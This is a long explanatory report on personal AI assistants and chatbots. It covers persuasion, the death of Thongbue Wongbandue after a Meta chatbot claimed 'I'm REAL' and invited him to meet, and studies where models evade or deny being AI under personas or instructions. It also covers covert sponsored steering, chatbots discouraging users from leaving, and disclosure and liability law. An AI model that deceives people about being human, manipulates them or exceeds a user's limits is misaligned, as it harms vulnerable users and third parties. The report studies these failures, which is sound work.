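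The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject. These mild forms of initiative nearly doubled the assistant's opportunities in three weeks. A proactive assistant is therefore less limited by what users ask about. But an assistant that raises a subject too often arouses suspicion, as xAI's chatbot Grok did in May 2025 when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

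Hewitt and colleagues' experiment is the best available reason to doubt that chatbots are about to steer whole electorates. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of such effects outside studies, despite the strong results within them. Influence can also be harmless or useful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The six models in the experiment were not told to persuade, and all of them shifted opinions in similar ways. However, an average over thousands of people can hide severe harm to a few.

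### A death on the way to meet a chatbot

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. His wife knew of nobody he could be visiting. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructs what happened from interviews with the family and the transcript of his chats.

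The friend was "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot replied flirtatiously. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him, and when he suggested meeting before going any further, it proposed a visit that weekend. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL", gave an address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

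His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police said they couldn't stop him. On the evening of March 25 he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The chatbot clearly passed as human with him. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The small letters "AI" stayed under the name, near a blue tick like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. He wrote first, but the chatbot was also proactive, because it introduced the romance and suggested the meeting when he had asked for neither. Meta's internal rules did not restrict bots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet in person.

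Personal data played hardly any part. Nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that the chatbot read Wongbandue's email, calendar or location. The case shows that two of the properties can be enough to cause harm when the user is vulnerable. It also shows that information about a user can protect them. Wongbandue had told the chatbot about his stroke and confusion, which should have been reason enough for it to stop flirting. An assistant with access to his calendar might have seen the dementia screening and alerted his wife, if he had agreed to this beforehand.

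He was on that road because the chatbot, Big sis Billie, had invited him to a flat that did not exist. The fall was an accident, and a man in his condition might have fallen on another evening. His daughter accepted that a chatbot might tell him what he wanted to hear, but asked, "why did it have to lie?" Four months after his death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates when a Reuters reporter tried it. Meta declined to comment on the death.

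### Fraud

Wongbandue's wife had assumed that someone was luring him to New York to rob him. Her guess was sensible, because the conversation followed the pattern of a romance scam except that it included no demand for money.

Much of the evidence that AI could run such scams is indirect. In one experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Nobody was cheated, but a fraudster needs the same ability to get money from a stranger through conversation. The researchers attribute the AI's advantage largely to how quickly it can supply information. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

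Other experiments have tested these abilities separately. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study usually took a cloned voice for the real person, and Jarin and colleagues got Gemini to send private facts to an outsider. Together these results suggest that a criminal could combine a familiar voice, a well-chosen moment and a true detail. They don't measure how often criminals do this, or how much of the resulting fraud would have happened without AI.

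Fraud can be profitable even though hidden persuasion has only a small effect on voters, because it needs to work on very few people, while changing an election requires persuading many. A scheme that fools one person in 10,000 would still have 100 victims after a million attempts, and a survey of average attitudes would not detect the effect. Removing any of the three properties helps. Calling a relative back on a number already in the phone exposes the false identity, and a day's delay before a large transfer removes the advantage of timing. A connected assistant that serves its user well could also notice that a message claiming to be from the bank came from an unfamiliar address.

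### Fifty acts a day

An honest assistant can also do a lot of harm through ordinary mistakes. Suppose it performs 50 actions a day for each user, such as filing an email or moving a meeting, and gets one in every 1,000 wrong. It will make about 18 errors a year for each user, or about 18 million a year for a million users.

Most of those errors will be trivial, so their total number is a poor measure of harm. The table divides the 50 acts into three kinds and gives each error a made-up amount of harm.

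| Kind of act | Acts a day | Errors a year | Harm per error | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects only the user and is easy to undo, such as filing an email | 40 | 14.6 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Affects someone else but is possible to put right, such as moving a meeting | 8 | 2.9 | 5 | 14.6 |
| Affects someone else and is impossible to undo, such as revealing an illness | 2 | 0.7 | 100 | 73 |

The two irreversible acts are 4% of what the assistant does, but they cause 71% of the harm. If the user reviewed those two each day and caught nine mistakes in ten, the total would fall from 102 to about 37. Reviewing the other 48 as well would lower the total by at most another 29, and the user would probably soon stop reading the requests.

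Some of this harm falls on people who have no assistant. In the table, each assistant makes about 3.7 errors a year that affect someone else. If a woman corresponds with 50 people, five of whom use such an assistant, and each assistant's errors fall evenly on its user's 50 contacts, an error will affect her roughly every three years without her having agreed to the risk.

People make mistakes too. A busy user who does only ten of the 50 daily tasks by hand and gets one in 100 wrong makes about 36 errors a year. That is twice as many as the assistant makes while doing five times the work. The other 40 tasks stay undone, and some of them will be bills to pay or friends to answer. These error rates are invented, but they show why an assistant's errors are a poor argument against it unless we also count the mistakes people would make and the tasks they would leave undone without it.

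A person who sends the wrong email usually remembers writing it and can apologise, but a user may learn of an assistant's email only when the recipient complains. Human mistakes are also mostly independent of one another, while a million assistants that run on the same model can all go wrong on the same day. If an update raised the error rate to one in 200, a million assistants would make 250,000 errors that day instead of 50,000. The company could also fix all the assistants with the next update, whereas a million people would each have to learn from their own mistakes.

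## Does it help to tell people they are talking to a machine?

A chatbot can no longer pass as human once it tells people that it is an AI system. This disclosure takes only a sentence, and it removes one of the three properties that are dangerous in combination. Disclosure can aim to respect people by giving them a true picture of the conversation, to change what they do, or to prevent harm. A notice may achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. For example, a man who knows that his companion is a program has been treated honestly, but he may still neglect his friends for it.

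Of the arguments for telling people they are talking to a machine, the one based on respect depends least on experiments. Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, argues that people expect the other party in a conversation to mean what they say, and so need to know when it is a machine. On this view, companies owe people the information even if it doesn't change what they do. Satisfaction scores also miss some of people's preferences. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people often want a human listener even when they think the machine's words are better. They can act on that preference only if they know whether a person or a machine is answering.

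### When a label changes behaviour

Evidence from sales calls suggests that people care whether they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned a call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as before.

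*Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), an account from Temple University, where Luo works, adds the condition that companies don't reveal the chatbot. The sales lost through disclosure show that many customers would not have bought from a machine they recognised, which supports the argument that hiding it interferes with their choice, though a company may well see those losses as a cost of honesty. Telling customers later in the call reduced the loss, but by then they had heard much of the pitch believing the caller was human.

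Disclosure can also make people less cooperative. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating. Some played against a person and some against a bot, and the researchers misled about half of them about which it was. Players cooperated slightly more with bots than with people, but disclosing that the partner was a bot cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

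People might reasonably accept hidden bots in exchange for better results, but a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree to a general policy in advance, and compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. However, an audition jury knows that the screen is there, while someone answering the phone wouldn't know whether the policy applied to that call.

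Telling people that a reply came from an AI can remove the AI's advantage in emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave participants replies from either an AI or an untrained person, and varied which source they were told the reply came from. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled out, according to USC (2024), so people felt about equally heard by the AI and the human when the replies were honestly labelled.

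Telling people they are talking to a machine can also benefit them. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 American workers to imagine that a supervisor had been rude to them for arriving late. All heard the same recorded words of comfort, but some believed the words came from an AI and others believed they came from a coworker. The AI group reported less stress (2.97 against 3.39 on a five-point scale) and less fear of being judged (3.00 against 3.45). A second experiment found similar differences when the human was a stranger at a support hotline. Both experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, but a 2023 experiment with real conversations also found that AI support reduced the fear of judgement and improved wellbeing.

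Knowing that a listener is a machine can make people less afraid of being judged, which probably matters more to someone who is embarrassed. It can also make the listener's attention seem less valuable, and that probably matters more to someone who wants to be important to somebody. The evidence gives little reason to hide the fact that the listener is a machine from people who want support without being judged.

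### Persuasion often survives the label

Labels do much less to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

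Labels also made little difference to persuasion in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one, which nearly everyone remembered afterwards. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew.

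That makes the experiment a poor guide to how disclosure affects someone who really believes they are talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, come closer to that case, finding that a model could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they took it for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots weaken these beliefs despite being perceived as AI.

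Several things could explain why a label ruined sales calls but hardly affected political arguments. A buyer has to trust the seller, while an argument built on facts is equally good whoever makes it. Luo and colleagues also found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly, and far more people have such experience now than in 2019. Customers could also hang up, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. The sales result held after the researchers allowed for people who hung up, so hanging up can't be the whole explanation. But a label may protect people partly by helping them decide whether to start a conversation, which these persuasion experiments couldn't measure.

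When AI labels do lower trust, they can lower it in true claims as well as false ones, which makes them a weak defence against misinformation. In two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate.

### Reminders in long relationships

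Some users of companion chatbots still need to know that they are talking to a machine months after they read the first notice. Public Citizen proposes repeating the notice, and some American laws now require this. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper from February 2026 that reminders may fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite studies in which users became strongly attached to companions they knew were not human. Some users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human could make them lonelier.

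Experts disagree most about when to remind users that they are talking to a machine. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, when users are most likely to forget. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder may do the most harm at these moments and might be less harmful in a calmer conversation. They want research into when to send reminders and when to pause them. Nobody has yet compared the two timings in a trial, so anyone who schedules a reminder every few hours is guessing how it will affect users who may be in crisis.

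A less humanlike design could work without interrupting anyone. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. But people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, and tended to want company more. The study didn't vary the chatbot's design, so it doesn't show that a less humanlike one would have changed this effect.

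*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that companion chatbots for teenagers be warm but honest about being machines. They should not express jealousy or distress when a user logs off, and they should let users delete memories or leave without guilt. This seems a better starting point than reminding users that they are talking to a machine, because a chatbot that begs someone to stay undermines those reminders.

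### Do chatbots admit it when people ask?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while it plays a persona with another name. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 set a default against misleading users but did not count role-play as lying. Both companies therefore had to distinguish sincere questions from role-play.

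*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot may stay in its role and say yes if a user asks "Are you my girlfriend?", but must say that it is an AI if the user asks "Are you a human?" The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, favour this rule because it leaves role-play intact and also works over the phone, where there is no screen for a label. A business can delete a label from its website, but it would find it harder to remove a behaviour trained into the model. The researchers reject a universal "safe word" that would force any chatbot to identify itself, since many people would never learn it and criminals would know which phrase to disable.

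Current models don't reliably admit to being AI when asked. *RealityTest* (2026), also from the institute, asked 17 text models directly whether they were AI, using questions that real people had written. The models were playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, and their instructions didn't mention disclosure. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI 92% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 86% and its older GPT-4o 13%. Google's models were among the lowest. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model.

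The researchers then gave the best performers different instructions.

| Instructions | Share of direct questions to which the models admitted being an AI |
|---|---|
| No role | 75% to 91% |
| A role, such as customer service agent | 52% to 78% |
| Also told "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 said it was an AI in almost 90% of its answers when it had no role, but in below 5% with the last instruction. The remaining answers include evasions as well as claims to be human. A rule against denying being an AI still allows evasions, which are of little use to someone who wants to know. An evasion would not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who repeatedly asked Big sis Billie whether it was real.

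Giving a chatbot a professional role can also make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI, even without an instruction to hide it. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 openly available models questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. Without a professional role, the models mentioned being an AI in over 99% of answers. When given the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, they did so in 36.2%, and some described medical training they never had. The questions didn't ask outright whether the speaker was an AI, so the results measure how often the models volunteered this fact, not how often they would deny it.

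Diep also found a partial remedy. Telling the "neurosurgeon" models to answer honestly if anyone asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A business that wants an honest chatbot can easily add the specific instruction, but this doesn't protect users from a business that wants a dishonest one. When Gausen and colleagues put a similar instruction before an order to hide that the model was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25%.

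Even a perfectly honest model would help only people who ask. In *RealityTest*, 784 people read or heard part of a conversation and said what they would ask to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of their questions were direct. The share was lower in dating scenarios, probably because a direct question could offend a real person. If 31% of people with doubts ask directly, and the chatbot admits to being an AI 66% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when playing a role, about 20% of them learn the truth by asking directly. Honest answers don't help people who have no doubts, such as a parent who hears a cloned voice begging for ransom.

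### Where a notice at the start falls short

A label on a message sent in a user's name needs to show whether the user approved it, as well as that AI was involved. A line such as "Drafted with AI and approved by Ana" or "Sent by Ana's assistant, not yet read by Ana" would tell the recipient whether to treat a promise in the message as Ana's. An assistant could add the right line automatically, since the software records whether she approved the message.

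Users have a reason to resist AI labels, because readers often penalise any sign of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice from a "human + AI" as less reliable and empathetic than advice from a human, and no better on either measure than advice from an AI alone. A doctor who carefully checks an AI draft would therefore gain nothing with readers by saying so. Altay and Gilardi found that readers of headlines marked as AI-generated assumed AI had done everything. A single label for everything from corrected spelling to a fully automatic reply is therefore likely to mislead people, and it encourages writers to hide minor help from AI.

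Someone on the phone may miss the opening announcement that they are talking to a machine, or join the call after it. A slightly robotic voice, or a faint tone repeated throughout the call, would keep signalling this without interrupting the conversation. Honest companies could adopt either cheaply, although some callers would find the voice unpleasant or harder to follow.

A visible label also doesn't make the rest of a message true. In CU Boulder's *#Chatterbots*, Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of AI, discusses a Meta chatbot that posed as a parent to reassure another parent about local schools. Its account was clearly labelled as an AI. The parent could tell from the label that the chatbot had no child, but the chatbot still couldn't offer the local experience the parent was looking for.

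### Marks on machines and credentials for people

All these notices depend on someone choosing to be honest. Two other approaches try to help when the sender isn't.

| Approach | How it helps | What it misses | Cost to privacy and anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in AI text or audio | Software can check where a message came from | Models that add no mark, and marks that editing or compression destroys | Low, unless the mark also identifies the user |
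| Proof-of-personhood credential | A website can check that a person holds an account | Whether that person wrote the message | Can be low by design, but someone must first verify each person |

Gausen and colleagues consider hidden marks more useful for checking after a conversation than during it, and synthetic speech is still hard to detect in a live call. The recipient also has to know that a checking tool exists and how to read its results.

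Proof of personhood takes the opposite approach and lets people show that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that people could get from a government or another trusted issuer. Each issuer must give a person only one credential, so that nobody can easily use theirs to run a thousand supposedly separate accounts. Cryptography must also let people prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are, and prevent the issuer and the websites from linking their activity across sites.

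This would protect anonymity better than asking everyone to upload a passport, but the issuer still needs a way to recognise people it has already enrolled. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in the country in March 2024. A credential could also exclude people who lack documents or distrust the issuer, and people could sell or lend theirs. If websites required one for ordinary reading and writing, an issuer that refused someone could shut them out of much of public life.

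Credentials would have made the Reddit experiment harder, because each account would have needed a real person behind it. They do much less about personal assistants, because a dot that writes from its owner's verified account passes the check even if the owner has never seen the message.

### What has it read, and for whom is it acting?

People can know they are talking to a machine without knowing what it has been set up to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. People argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, but they didn't leave the conversation sooner.

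The group saw the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The effect might also wear off if people saw such notices every day, and a dishonest campaign could misstate its purpose. Even so, this is much better evidence of protection than studies of the AI label alone have produced.

A brief commercial notice may not be enough to counter a chatbot's persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue and secretly designated a fifth of the titles as "sponsored". With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added, the figure was 55.5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

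Afterwards, participants could swap their book for a dollar. When they learned the full purpose of the experiment, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so these had probably not made clear how the chatbot was steering them. The label "Sponsored" identifies a product but doesn't explain that the friendly adviser has been told to sell it. In the political experiment, the quoted instructions did show people what the chatbot had been told to do. The low stakes may matter too, since a promoted novel can be as enjoyable as any other.

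Telling people about a chatbot's interests can also reduce their trust in an honest company. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people in the groups that came to see a model as biased found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. That is acceptable when the bias is real, but a false accusation could lead people to distrust good information.

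A connected assistant should also disclose how it uses personal data, though none of these experiments tested that kind of disclosure. For example, it could tell its user, "I'm suggesting this clinic because of yesterday's email from your doctor. The clinic pays us for bookings." The user could then object to the use of the email, discount the advice, or accept both. A general notice that the assistant "uses connected apps" gives the user much less to act on.

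Outsiders should get a shorter explanation, because a full one could leak private facts, such as Ana's scan. Her manager only needs to know that the assistant works for Ana and can read and store any reply. Ana can see the full list of what it has read.

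## What does the law require, and what does it leave out?

European Union law already requires companies that offer assistants there to give Ana's manager part of that explanation. The assistant must identify itself as AI, and official guidance says it should also name the person it works for. American state laws mostly cover other situations, such as a company's customer service chatbot or a child's AI companion.

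### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, to design any system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know it is AI by the time the first interaction begins. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* gives the article's current text.

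The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed other deadlines in the Act but not this one, according to the law firm Cobalt. Article 50 also requires hidden, machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images and sound. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add them, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

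The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They limit the exception for obvious cases to those where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot doesn't.

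A company can't meet the duty with a line in its terms and conditions or a watermark that only software can read. A tone during a phone call can support a spoken notice but can't replace it. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, health advice and conversations with children or elderly people. A chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks or seems confused about what it is, a standard that even the best model in *RealityTest* would not meet.

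The guidelines explicitly require assistants that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, for example with a label at the top of an email. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people must build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* objects that the guidelines go further than the Act, because they cover any agent capable of interacting with people, while the Act covers systems "intended" to do so. A company could raise that objection in court, but it would help little with an assistant like Muse, which Meta advertises as a negotiator.

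No label is necessary if a person has "properly reviewed" the text and sends it as their own. Giving a chatbot standing permission to send email clearly doesn't meet that condition. Approving forty drafts a day without reading them is a less clear case. The word "properly" suggests that this doesn't count as review, but a regulator would have trouble proving how carefully the user had read the drafts.

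People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under Article 50, so when an AI assistant sends a private email, only the assistant's maker has to ensure that the recipient learns it came from an AI. Systems built solely for scientific research are also exempt, and the Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. This exemption might also cover a future study like the one on Reddit if the researchers built their own system for it, but research ethics and data-protection law would still apply.

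### Disclosure in California

California has had a law about bots since 2019, but it covers few of the cases in this debate. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law would not cover the Reddit accounts or a false condolence letter, because neither involves a sale or a vote.

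The definition of a bot narrows the law further. According to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), a bot is an automated account where software is responsible for all or substantially all of the activity. A mailbox in which Ana writes half the messages and her assistant writes the rest probably isn't one. AB 410 would have closed much of this gap. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill would have required bots to identify themselves in their first message and answer later questions about their identity truthfully. Microsoft supported the bill, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

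Lawmakers did pass a narrower customer service bill, which takes effect in January 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must clearly disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company must provide one within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, or at least make a good-faith effort to do so.

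The law would have prohibited Brenda's "I'm real!" if the estate agency using it was large enough, but many are not. The law also leaves out services that have a free version, including much of social media. It covers only chatbots that work for a business, so it doesn't apply to an AI assistant that phones a restaurant for its user.

### Companion chatbots and children

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws on companion chatbots that twelve states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Most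 also protect minors from sexual content and from tactics that keep them talking or make them emotionally dependent.

Washington has the strictest law on chatbots passing as human, because it requires providers to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors. Big sis Billie's "I'm REAL" would therefore break Washington's law from next year, but New Jersey, where Thongbue Wongbandue lived, is not among the twelve states.

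Most of these laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time. Five states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, which could include a general assistant such as a dot. California has strengthened its law with SB 1119. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that the bill requires risk assessments, independent child-safety audits, age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat.

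New York added a second, much stricter law in October 2026. Other states mostly require "reasonable measures" against emotional harm, the law firm Fox Rothschild notes, whereas New York prohibits specific features outright. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known as S9051B, lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors from January 1, 2027. Several of them concern matters that earlier laws hardly touched:

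- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
- implying that it has a personal relationship with the user
- presenting output as its own opinion, or making emotional appeals
- asking about the user's emotions unprompted
- using health details or other personal matters that it learned from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

The last two items are rare legal limits on a chatbot's initiative and memory. But the memory rule covers only what a chatbot learned "from the user". The company could argue that a clinic appointment in a connected calendar came from the clinic, so the rule doesn't cover it.

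These limits could also prevent a chatbot from helping. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been cutting herself. Taken literally, the law forbids the chatbot to use that information on Wednesday, or to ask unprompted how she is feeling. New York's earlier companion law still requires a response if she mentions self-harm again, and lawmakers may reasonably think that software shouldn't monitor a troubled child. But a friend or a teacher would remember what she said. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and could use them to clarify whether a chatbot may follow up in such cases.

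In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for humanlike AI services that covered adults as well as children. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy exit from the conversation, and a human to take over when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Companies would also have needed separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The exit rule is directly relevant to the finding by De Freitas and colleagues that some chatbots try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. Most American laws restrict this practice only for minors, if at all.

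### Other people's messages and calls

Chatbot laws so far mostly protect the person talking to the chatbot. Other people whose messages an assistant reads have to rely on older laws about personal data and wiretapping.

The main European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal reasons, so a man may let software sort emails from his sister. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the software, which needs a lawful basis for using the sister's data. It will often claim a "legitimate interest", which she can object to. Health information needs a further justification, such as her explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule covers all of it. Mailboxes contain both, so the ruling,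 if applied strictly, would make it hard to run any assistant that reads a whole mailbox.

The GDPR also requires companies to inform people whose data they got from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company with millions of users will probably claim that exception, since it would otherwise have to contact all their correspondents. The sister then has the right to see, correct and delete her data, but no way of knowing that she should use it. Her position is weaker in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. California's main privacy law, as passed in 2018, let people demand deletion only of information that the business had collected from them, which would exclude anything it learned about the sister from her brother.

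Wiretapping law gives outsiders more power because they can sue. US federal law allows a recording if one participant consents. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call or to read a message in transit. Courts there disagree about AI services that listen to calls on behalf of a business. Some treat the service as the business's tool, like a tape recorder, while others treat it as an eavesdropper if its provider could use the conversation for the provider's own purposes.

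In February 2025, in *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge took the second view and let a lawsuit over Google's call-centre software continue. The plaintiffs, who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu, had to show only that Google was able to train its models on their calls, not that it had done so. That August, Justin Brewer sued the transcription company Otter.ai, with which he had no account, after its software joined a video meeting he was in. Brewer alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used the recording for training. Both cases depend on what the company did, or could do, with the recorded material for its own purposes.

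These laws help less with email. An assistant that opens delivered mail with the recipient's permission usually isn't intercepting anything. People without Gmail accounts once sued Google because it scanned their messages for advertising purposes before delivery. Google settled by changing when it scanned them. A sender has much less legal basis for objecting to what happens after delivery.

### Who answers for what an agent does?

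An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or make it pay. The law has to attribute its acts to the user, the company that made it, or a business that uses it to deal with customers.

A business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, but a court seems very unlikely to accept the airline's argument.

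Users can also be bound by deals their assistant makes. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did, so a user who lets an assistant buy things will usually have to pay for them.

The question is harder when an assistant exceeds its instructions, for example by paying $900 when the user set a limit of $600. If a human agent did this, the seller could often hold the employer to the deal if the employer had given the seller reason to think the agent had authority. Courts haven't settled whether the same reasoning applies to software. Applying it would be sensible, because the seller can't see the limit and the user chose the assistant. The user could then try to recover the money from the assistant's maker, but the maker's terms of service will probably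 limit what it owes.

Makers face more legal risk from claims about physical injury. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injuries, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs. The directive doesn't cover a breach of privacy by itself, so they would need another law if the agent revealed an illness to their employer.

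Since January 2026, under a California law called AB 316, anyone sued for harm that involved AI also can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. If Scott Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in a Californian court, the operator couldn't escape liability by blaming the agent, though they could still dispute whether the post was defamatory or whether they had been careless. Shambaugh would first have to find out who the operator was. The Commission's rule that an agent must name the person it acts for would help, but only if the operator hadn't told the agent to do otherwise.

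### One email under all these laws

Suppose Ana wants to rent a holiday cottage from a stranger, Ruth. She tells her assistant to find somewhere for under $600 and lets it send emails without checking with her. It writes to Ruth from Ana's address and signs with Ana's name: "My sister Clara has just had surgery, so we need a bedroom on the ground floor. Could you do $550?" The assistant read about the surgery in an email from Clara. Ruth agrees, and the assistant confirms the booking before Ana has read any of these emails.

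The table assumes that all three women live in the EU for the European laws and in California for the others.

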